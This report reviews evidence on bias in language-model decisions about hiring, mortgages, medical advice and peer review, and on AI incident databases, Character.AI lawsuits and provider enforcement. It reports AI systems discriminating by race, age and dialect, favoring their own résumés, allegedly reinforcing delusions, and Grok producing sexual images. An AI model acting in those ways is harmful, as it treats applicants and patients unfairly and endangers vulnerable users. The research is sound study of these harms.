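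"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" measured bias as the change in the log-odds of a "yes", compared with a 60-year-old white man. If that man had a 50% chance of approval, a score of +1 for another group would mean its members had a 73% chance. When the prompt stated race and sex, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and non-white people, and it disfavored people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the model had to infer race and gender from names.

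The model's bias was similar across decisions, from loans to security clearances. Black applicants had an advantage over white applicants in almost every scenario, and older applicants were either at a disadvantage or unaffected. The study should have detected any bias specific to housing, employment and credit, but the results show no clear sign of one.

Only 29 of the 70 scenarios had gone to human raters, and some were flawed. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reused the scenarios and discarded five. Tamkin and colleagues had treated every "yes" as good for the person, but in one of the five it meant suspending someone's account. These five would not overturn a pattern that held across nearly all the rest, but the results come from Claude 2.0, which is long out of date. Newer models show smaller effects in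 this kind of short prompt, as Karvonen and Marks found, and larger ones when the prompt resembles real work.

### Medicine, dialect, advice and peer review

Most providers also restrict medical uses. Omar and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of bias in medical advice. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, changing only the description of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

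The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

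A loan approval is nearly always good for the applicant, but extra medical attention may not be good for a patient. An unnecessary psychiatric referral can delay treatment of a broken wrist, and a simple count of favorable answers would miss that harm.

Some medical bias involves traits that the three civil rights statutes barely cover. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found bias by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance status. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication.

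The way someone writes can also change a model's judgment. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning the writer's race. The models matched African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of a crime. Instructions to be fair hid the bias without removing it. Dialect matters wherever people write to a model directly, including in sectors no provider restricts.

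Models can also give different advice depending on who seems to be asking. Keita and colleagues' review cites Salinas and colleagues (2024), who found less favorable advice for people with names associated with women and minorities. It also cites Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025), who compared three tasks and found the most bias in salary negotiation advice, while the same models showed negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions. A rule requiring human review of employers' decisions would not protect a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request, because she is making that decision herself.

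None of the five providers' lists includes scientific publishing, where models show a bias that has little to do with race or sex. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that models reviewing research papers strongly favored authors from highly ranked institutions and gave higher ratings to senior researchers and those with more publications. In a few cases they overcompensated and favored lower-ranked ones. Models already influence real reviews. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that a large machine-learning conference gave reviewers AI feedback in 2025 and that 27% of them updated their reviews.

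Hiring has a similar bias that no civil rights statute covers. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models favor résumés they wrote. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. If older or poorer applicants use these tools less, this bias could produce a disparate impact, but a test that changes only the names on résumés would not detect it.

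### Whether the listed sectors show more bias

| Study | Decision | What the test changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Phone interview | Name | From 2.1 points for White names to 3.0 points for Black names, depending on the model |
| Karvonen and Marks | Job interview | Signals of race or sex, in a realistic prompt | Up to 12 points for Black and female candidates |
| Bowen and colleagues | Mortgage approval | Stated race | 8.5 points against Black applicants |
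| Bowen and colleagues | Mortgage approval | Name | 1.3 points against Black applicants |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgage approval | Neighborhood | Almost none to 20.6 points against minority areas, depending on the model |
| Omar and colleagues | Mental health assessment | Patient's description | Six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups |
| Xu | Shortlist | Who wrote the résumé | 23% to 60% more likely for AI-written résumés |

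These figures can't be used to rank the sectors, partly because they are in different units. If a model recommended a mental health assessment for 1% of other patients and 6% of LGBTQIA+ patients, their rate would be six times as high, but the gap would be only 5 percentage points, smaller than the mortgage gap for stated race. The size of the gap also depends heavily on how a test signals identity. In one mortgage study, replacing a stated race with a name cut the gap by about 85%.

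The study of 70 decisions avoids both problems by using one model and one measure, and it found similar bias across sectors. Jobs and loans have probably been studied more because they are easier to test. Labor economists had sent out fictitious résumés for decades, so researchers already had a method. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report each mortgage application and the reasons for any denial, and both mortgage studies used those records. Landlords publish nothing comparable, which may be why there is less evidence on rental decisions.

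Similar bias can still do more harm in some sectors than in others. A refused mortgage does more harm than a refused refund, which is a reason to restrict AI use in mortgage lending first. But the same reasoning supports restricting its use in medical care and parole decisions.

### Do human reviewers correct the model?

The usual condition in provider policies is human review, on the assumption that a person will notice when a model is unfair. Wilson and colleagues tested that assumption with 528 people in the United States, who each had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants who avoided the fifth had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

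For high-status jobs, participants without AI recommendations favored the White candidates 49% of the time. When the recommendations favored White candidates about as often as real models had in the researchers' simulation (74%), participants favored them 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, the figure fell to 25%. Participants resisted slightly, and only when the recommendations were completely one-sided, still favoring the recommended group about 90% of the time.

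Participants who rated the AI's advice as poor still followed it to a large extent. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made participants about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argued that rules requiring a human in the loop are inadequate.

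Most of the participants were not professional recruiters, and four minutes is not long. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by the European Commission's research center, for which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

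Some professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had a system that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its recommendations as often as the second group followed the fair system's. Without AI, the professionals slightly favored women. With the discriminatory system they favored men, and with the fair one the gender gap disappeared.

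Neither group followed the software closely. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they probably reduced its bias without removing it. They also overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, and the bias by nationality remained. In interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

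This is a serious problem for the review clauses. The professionals were qualified, had the power to change the outcome and had been warned about the bias, which roughly meets the conditions in Anthropic's policy and the EU guidance on automated decisions. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a human in an advisory role was "not by itself a sufficient guardrail". Six months later, Anthropic replaced its bans with human-review conditions.

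Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scored how evenly recruiting treated men and women, with higher scores being fairer. AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, recruiters' choices from those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters' own searches without recommendations scored 0.813. Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, these recruiters could search for candidates the AI had not suggested. Human review may therefore work better when the reviewer has information or options that the model did not provide.

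These experiments tested only whether reviewers correct bias. A loan officer might miss a pattern of bias across 500 applicants but notice that the model misread one applicant's income, and that could be reason enough to have a review clause.

### What restriction costs

Withholding AI from a decision usually leaves it to people, who may be less fair. Pisanelli (2022) compared a simple language model with recruiters screening real applications. According to *Computer says 'no'* (2023), the software cut the gap between men and women in interview invitations by almost two-thirds. In Gao and colleagues' test, only one of the 13 newer models showed a wider racial gap than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters measured among human employers.

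AI can also help applicants show what they can do. In 2025, the economists Jabarian and Henkel reported a field experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interview with a human recruiter, interview with an AI voice agent, or choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days.

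A flat ban on AI in hiring would have ruled out both tools. A human-review condition would have allowed the interviews, because people already made the decisions. It would have reduced the résumé screener's benefits more, because they came partly from replacing the recruiter's judgment. If a recruiter had reviewed every rejection, some of the old gap might have returned, much as the European professionals applied their own preferences when using a fair system.

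Restriction is also harder to justify if a simple change to the prompt reduces bias. When Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" to their mortgage prompt, the approval gap between Black and white borrowers disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. A version that mentioned fair lending law was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. Tamkin and colleagues also sharply reduced Claude 2.0's bias by telling it that discrimination was illegal, and its decisions otherwise changed little.

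Later tests suggest that instructing a model not to discriminate is a less reliable fix. Karvonen and Marks included such instructions in every prompt, and bias still appeared once they added company details. Agarwal and colleagues told models that neighborhood demographics must not affect the decision, but that did not consistently narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. An instruction seems to work best when the prompt is short and states race openly. Real applications are usually longer and contain less obvious clues to race.

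Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal activity. They compared this activity when the model processed text about people of different races or sexes, and found the direction in which it differed. They then shifted the activity for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction, so that the model could no longer easily distinguish the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, usually with little loss of general ability. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would have to rely on the provider to apply it.

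### What laboratory tests leave out

A paired test can detect disparate treatment but will miss much disparate impact. The two applicants are identical apart from the changed trait, so a model that rejects everyone with a thin credit history would pass. The tenants who sued SafeRent complained about that kind of scoring. To detect disparate impact, researchers would need to run a model on a realistic mix of applicants and compare the outcomes by group.

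Most of these tests vary race or sex, while the nationwide claim against Workday concerns age. The few results on age all show bias against older people. Claude 2.0 disfavored people over 60, and GPT-4 Turbo approved mortgages for 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than for 30-year-olds and recommended higher interest rates for them. Bias against older people may therefore be more consistent than racial bias in hiring, which changes direction depending on the model.

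An average gap is also a poor measure of repeated rejection. If 20 employers use different recruiters, an applicant whom one recruiter dislikes still has 19 other chances. But if all 20 use the same model with the same prompt, one quirk in its judgment could lead every employer to reject the applicant, even if the model treats racial groups equally on average.

The largest gap in the evidence is how many real decisions depend on these models. Bowen and colleagues did not expect lenders to use a general-purpose chatbot to underwrite mortgages, and National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reported that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions about new loans. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of lenders had adopted AI by 2024, but that figure includes uses from sorting documents to scoring risk.

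Automated underwriting of US mortgages already relies largely on government systems that do not consider race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that differences in risk explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. At least some of that remainder reflected risk factors the researchers could not observe directly. The remaining gap, which comes from the lending system a language model would replace, is much smaller than the gaps in many of the laboratory tests.

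Automated decisions are probably more common in hiring than in lending. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, though not necessarily with a language model. The number of people affected depends on how widely a model is used, so even a 20-point gap would affect nobody if no lender used the model. A 2-point gap across a million job applications would affect about 20,000 people. Employers and their software suppliers have the records needed to calculate how many people are actually affected, but applicants usually don't know whether a model read their application.

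## Incident records, complaints and enforcement reports

Laboratory tests measure how a model treats invented applicants. Researchers looking for harm to real people mostly use three public collections of reported cases. Few of the recent cases concern housing, jobs or credit, and many more involve scams, political fakes, sexual images or chatbot conversations. But the collections depend on news coverage, and rejected job applicants make the news far less often than victims of deepfakes.

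### How the collections gather cases

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone. Most are news stories, and editors combine the stories about one event into a single numbered incident. The numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The incidents vary widely in harm. In Incident 1825, an autonomous bus in Japan hit a stone wall and injured nobody. In Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance-scam ring allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people.

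The MIT tracker labels these cases but collects none of its own. It has classified 1,600 incidents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). A language model classifies each one in two steps (Mylius 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). It first summarizes the reports and assigns the incident to one of seven risk domains, such as misinformation or malicious use. It then rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, including financial loss and differential treatment. The second step uses only the facts, because reporters' commentary had misled the model. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, so the tracker is better for finding broad patterns than for comparing two cases.

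The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has automated the whole process. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and picks out about 1,000 events that involve AI. OpenAI models then sort those events into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and unrelated news. The monitor relies on the press, but the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would bring in more cases about hiring and lending.

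The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Some entries describe no actual harm, such as Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity and a Danish central bank warning about cyber risk. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) kept only the OECD records that described actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents. They added 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and a similar British-run repository, for a total of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

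The collections are not independent, because the MIT tracker uses the AI Incident Database's cases and the OECD's software scans the same kind of news that people submit to the database. If journalists overlook a type of harm, all of them will undercount it.

### What the reports are about

Malicious use accounted for 43% of the 9,001 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' set, and failures of the AI system itself for 13%. On an older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious use made up 35% of all reports but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 malicious-use incidents recorded by then, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Malicious use is still the largest domain on the tracker's more recent page, and making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the systems involved.

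Daniel Atherton, editor of the AI Incident Database, groups new cases by theme every three months. The table combines the May to July figures from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) with those from the previous roundup.

| Type of harm | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 10 | 19 |
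| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 | 18 |
| Misuse of identity, privacy or reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 | 11 |
| Software agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Policing and public institutions | 7 | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | No such group | 5 |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 | No such group |
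| Total | 109 | 148 |

Four of the 148 cases from May to July (2.7%) concern jobs or housing, and none concerns a lending decision. One is a lawsuit alleging that Eightfold, a hiring-software company, secretly scored job applicants. Another alleges that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. The others are a dispute over software replacing hospital nurses and a claim that a San Diego landlord used an algorithm to set rents. Only the Meta case alleges unequal treatment. The applicants sued Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, arguing that its scores were consumer reports, a claim that did not require them to show discrimination.

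Atherton warns that the groups do not measure how often each harm happens. The May to July batch, for instance, contains many political deepfakes from Kosovo because Atherton searched for older cases there that foreign media had missed. A similar search of employment tribunal cases could change the figure for jobs.

The MIT tracker has no category for housing, jobs or credit. The closest substitute is its estimate of how each incident would rank under the EU AI Act, whose high-risk areas overlap heavily with providers' lists of restricted sectors. The tracker's more recent page puts 26% of incidents in the high-risk class, compared with 35% on the earlier page, and 5% in the class of banned uses, so about 70% fall outside both. The high-risk class includes policing, medical devices and infrastructure as well as hiring and lending, but it omits private landlords, whom the Act does not cover.

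Discrimination used to be much more prominent in incident records. *AI for All* (2024) examined 551 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 575 from the British-run repository, all collected in 2023, and found that almost half related to diversity and inclusion, with race the most common issue. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that before 2023 the systems most often involved were autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. Incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious use grew eightfold from 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

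OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote their first sector rules in 2023, when a list built around unfair decisions would have matched the incident record better than it would now. A falling count of discrimination reports does not mean that discrimination fell, because editors and journalists may have turned to deepfakes, which are newer and easier to show.

### Fraud and sexual images

Most of the scams use a face or voice the victim trusts. In Ontario, a deepfake of Prime Minister Mark Carney drew a senior into a cryptocurrency scheme that took nearly $1 million. In Albania, Croatia and Bulgaria, scammers used fake videos of well-known doctors to sell creams and joint remedies. These medical scams can also lead sick people to put off treatment.

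Sector rules would do little to stop these scams. A rule for medicine that requires a licensed professional would technically cover a fake doctor selling a cream, but the scammer is already breaking the rule against fraud. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ban fraud and sexual images of real people made without consent. These bans limit conduct and apply to every customer in any field.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether such a ban failed. Allmendinger and colleagues could not find a named provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious-use incidents, about 45%. When a scam video appears on Facebook, reporters can identify Meta as the platform but seldom know which tool made it. The scammer may have used a model from a company that bans fraud, or one that anyone can download and run without supervision.

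Synthetic sexual images account for 23 reports in the six months covered by the table, fewer than scams, but many of the victims are schoolchildren. Classmates made nude images of girls in Texas and Tasmania, and police accused a teacher in Queensland of making explicit images of students and staff. US federal prosecutors have begun bringing cases under the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI.

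The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of images. In early January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, by one estimate that Booth cites. At that rate, it would have made more than 160,000 in a day, but the database has only a few entries for the episode. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and New Mexico's justice department has since sued xAI, alleging that the chatbot generated sexual images of children in the state.

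### Character.AI and the suits over young users

Chatbot conversations can harm people even when nobody intends it. Recent cases in the AI Incident Database include a California teenager who overdosed after repeatedly asking ChatGPT about drugs, and a Florida man whose delusions Google's Gemini allegedly reinforced before his suicide. The database's *Large language model developers* lists a similar allegation by the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. In most of these cases, no court has tested the allegations about the chatbot's role.

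The best-known lawsuits concern Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented or imitated personalities. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She alleged that the app was a defective product that encouraged dependence, exposed a child to sexual conversation and gave no adequate warning. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued.

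Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She also allowed the product-liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In late 2025, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

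Facebook and Character.AI both withdrew a feature while private plaintiffs were suing them, but Character.AI restricted its feature by age, and the families suing it relied on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, not on a civil rights statute. A list of restricted sectors would not have helped a boy who was talking to a fictional character at home, because he was not asking for medical advice, applying for anything or waiting for a decision.

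The Character.AI lawsuits also show why restrictions by sector and by conduct can both fall short. A rule against encouraging self-harm is easy to write but hard to apply when the alleged harm built up over thousands of messages, many of them harmless on their own. An age limit is blunter and needs less judgment about each message, but it depends on knowing the user's age, just as Meta's housing rules depend on landlords declaring that their ads are for housing. In 2026, the AI Incident Database added the case of an 11-year-old who reportedly came across sexual and violent content on Character.AI in 2024.

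### Why the counts mislead

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that an incident count mixes together how many people are exposed to a system, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The count is roughly the product of the three.

Suppose software screens one million job applicants and wrongly rejects 20,000 of them. If one wrongful rejection in 10,000 leads to a news story, incident records will contain two cases. Suppose also that 1,000 people lose money to deepfake scams and one case in 20 makes the news. The records will then contain 50 scams, 25 times the number of wrongful rejections, even though wrongful rejections are actually 20 times as common. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real reporting rates for either harm.

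Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors in estimating how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. They found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that the 12 reports represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite reports, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The composite reports probably account for most of the total, so a single company statement can add more to the estimate than all the individual cases in the database.

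A rejected job applicant normally receives a short email that does not mention software, whereas a victim of a sexual deepfake usually learns about the image, even if she never learns who made it, and the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot can read the conversation. Applicants do sometimes find out that software rejected them, usually by luck. The OECD cites the case of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that settled with the EEOC for $365,000 in 2023 because its system excluded women over 55 and men over 60. One rejected applicant had reapplied with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. This was in effect a paired test, but few people apply twice for the same job with different dates of birth.

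Credit cases tend to come to light when people can compare results. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) includes New York's 2019 investigation of the Apple Card, which began after a software developer complained publicly that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The regulator found no evidence of deliberate discrimination but criticized the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The paper also lists a 2023 class action against Navy Federal Credit Union, filed after a CNN analysis of lenders' public mortgage records showed a wide gap between approvals for white and Black applicants. Landlords publish no such records, and the paper's housing cases mostly involve fair housing groups, which have the staff to investigate. For example, the National Fair Housing Alliance filed a complaint with HUD in 2024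 about Tenant Turner, a rental software company.

Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that public attention to AI raises the number of reports even if the harm stays the same. But as AI becomes routine, each incident gets less coverage. The number of lawsuits depends partly on how keen lawyers are to bring them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) studied 499 reported incidents and warned that they were probably not representative in scope or frequency.

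New reporting laws will fill few of these gaps. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but not to the public. Mengesha and colleagues say the Act's definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. California's law on frontier AI covers only the largest developers and the most extreme risks, such as loss of control over a model.

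### How statutes create a record of complaints

People can file complaints under housing, employment and credit discrimination law, and agencies count them. The National Fair Housing Alliance counted about 34,000 housing discrimination complaints in the United States in 2023 and about 32,000 in 2024. Private nonprofit groups handled roughly three-quarters of them, and HUD and state and local agencies took most of the rest. The EEOC received 88,531 new charges of workplace discrimination in the 2024 fiscal year.

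These totals are far larger than those in the AI incident databases, but they do not measure harm from AI either. More than half of the housing complaints alleged disability discrimination, often a landlord's refusal of a reasonable request, such as keeping an assistance animal. The published figures sort complaints by protected trait and type of transaction, but do not show whether software made the decision. An applicant rejected by a tenant-screening score may not know to mention it. Few complaints become news stories, so few enter the incident databases, even when AI was involved.

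The law therefore affects the evidence as well as the policies. If a landlord turns a woman away because she has children, she can complain to HUD, a state agency or a local nonprofit, and her complaint will appear in a national total. There is no such place to complain, and no such count, when a chatbot advises a woman to ask for a lower salary than a man. A company deciding which sectors are risky would find lawyers, statistics and past cases for housing, and almost nothing for salary advice. It might reasonably conclude that housing was the greater risk, but that conclusion would depend partly on which harms people can officially report.

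Fraud, like discrimination, is well documented in official complaints. The FBI's internet crime center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of over $16 billion, mostly from fraud. Again, there is no reliable figure for how much of this fraud involved AI. Complaint totals cannot be used to judge whether fraud or discrimination does more harm, because the fraud total is in dollars and the discrimination total mostly counts people.

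US company filings follow a similar pattern. Listed companies must tell investors about risks that matter to the business. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents to see whether the company involved had mentioned that type of risk in the report in force at the time or in the next one. Companies had mentioned the risk type for 67% of system failures, under half of discrimination and privacy incidents, and 2% of broad social harms, such as disinformation and surveillance.

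The researchers suggest that companies include a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. For example, a person refused a job can sue, but a country generally can't sue over widespread false news. The researchers could not observe the companies' actual costs, so this is an interpretation. It fits the pattern in usage policies, where the HEC sectors have both statutes and plaintiffs.

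Companies also disclose less about AI they deploy than about AI they provide. They had warned of the relevant risk before 58% of incidents involving a system they provided, but before only 24% of incidents involving someone else's system that they had deployed. Banks, employers and landlords are usually deployers, so HEC harms are more likely to occur where companies disclose least. Companies themselves reported what had happened in fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

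### How many people each harm could reach

Usage data give a rough idea of exposure, which incident counts leave out. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard reported in September 2025 that about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT roughly 18 billion messages a week. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play.

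Even 1.9% of 18 billion weekly messages is more than 340 million. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The chatbot presumably did not harm most of them, and it may have helped some. But they were exposed to possible harm, and no sector rule for housing, employment or credit applies to their conversations.

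Exposure in hiring may be even greater. The Society for Human Resource Management found in 2025 that 43% of the organizations it surveyed used AI for personnel work, up from 26% a year earlier. Recruiting was the most common use. In the *Mobley* case, Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. The number of those rejections that AI influenced is disputed. If it influenced 1% of them, and a flaw changed the result in 2% of that group, the flaw would have caused 220,000 rejections. The AI Incident Database added four cases about jobs or housing in three months.

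Renting and borrowing are harder to estimate. About 45 million American households rent, and landlords routinely buy tenant screening reports, many of which include a score or a recommendation. Mortgage lenders still rely mostly on older automated systems, not language models.

Most of these screening tools are specialized products such as SafeRent's and Workday's. An OpenAI or Anthropic usage policy affects screening only if the tool runs on one of those companies' models, or if a landlord or employer uses one of their chatbots directly. ChatGPT, by contrast, has hundreds of millions of users who could receive bad advice, and OpenAI controls both the model and the app they use. A provider's rules on self-harm could therefore affect more people today than its rules on tenant screening, even if screening software as a whole harms more tenants than chatbots do.

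### What providers report about enforcement

Providers publish some information about the customers they ban. OpenAI said that between February 2024 and October 2025 it disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies, and it described cases of hacking, scams, covert influence campaigns and surveillance by authoritarian governments. Anthropic's reports describe similar cases. In November 2025 it reported a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, and in 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

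Child sexual abuse material has the clearest numbers because US law requires companies to report it to a national clearinghouse. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. User growth, new features for uploading images and better detection explain part of the rise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the general point that a company that invests more in finding abuse will report more of it, so a high figure may reflect diligence.

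OpenAI's and Anthropic's public threat reports through 2025 do not describe any landlord, employer or lender who lost access for making decisions without human review. They do describe hiring fraud against employers. Both companies have banned accounts linked to North Korean workers who used AI to get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities.

A company might be warning or banning such customers without publishing anything, since small landlords are less interesting subjects for a threat report than state-backed hackers. These violations are also hard to detect. A request to write a phishing email can sometimes be recognized from its text, but when a bank sends a model 500 loan applications to rank, the request looks the same whether a loan officer will read every file or nobody will.

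When a landlord declares a housing campaign and selects forbidden targeting, Meta blocks the campaign with a hard error. Meta does not have to trust the landlord or investigate afterward, because the landlord selects the targeting in Meta's own form.

AI providers could copy only part of this. A provider could ask business customers to declare that they use a model for hiring, and could refuse obvious requests such as "reject all applicants over 55". It could also require customers to keep records of each review and check a sample. These measures would be weaker than Meta's error message, because Meta controls the whole process from the targeting form to the delivery of the ad, while a provider usually can't see what happens to the text its model produces.

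That may change as more people use AI agents that act on their own. If an agent running on OpenAI's systems sends the rejection emails itself, OpenAI can see the action and could make the agent wait for a person's approval. Its November 2026 policy, which covers "actions" instead of "decisions", would support such a check, though a click on an approval button would not prove that anyone had read the application.
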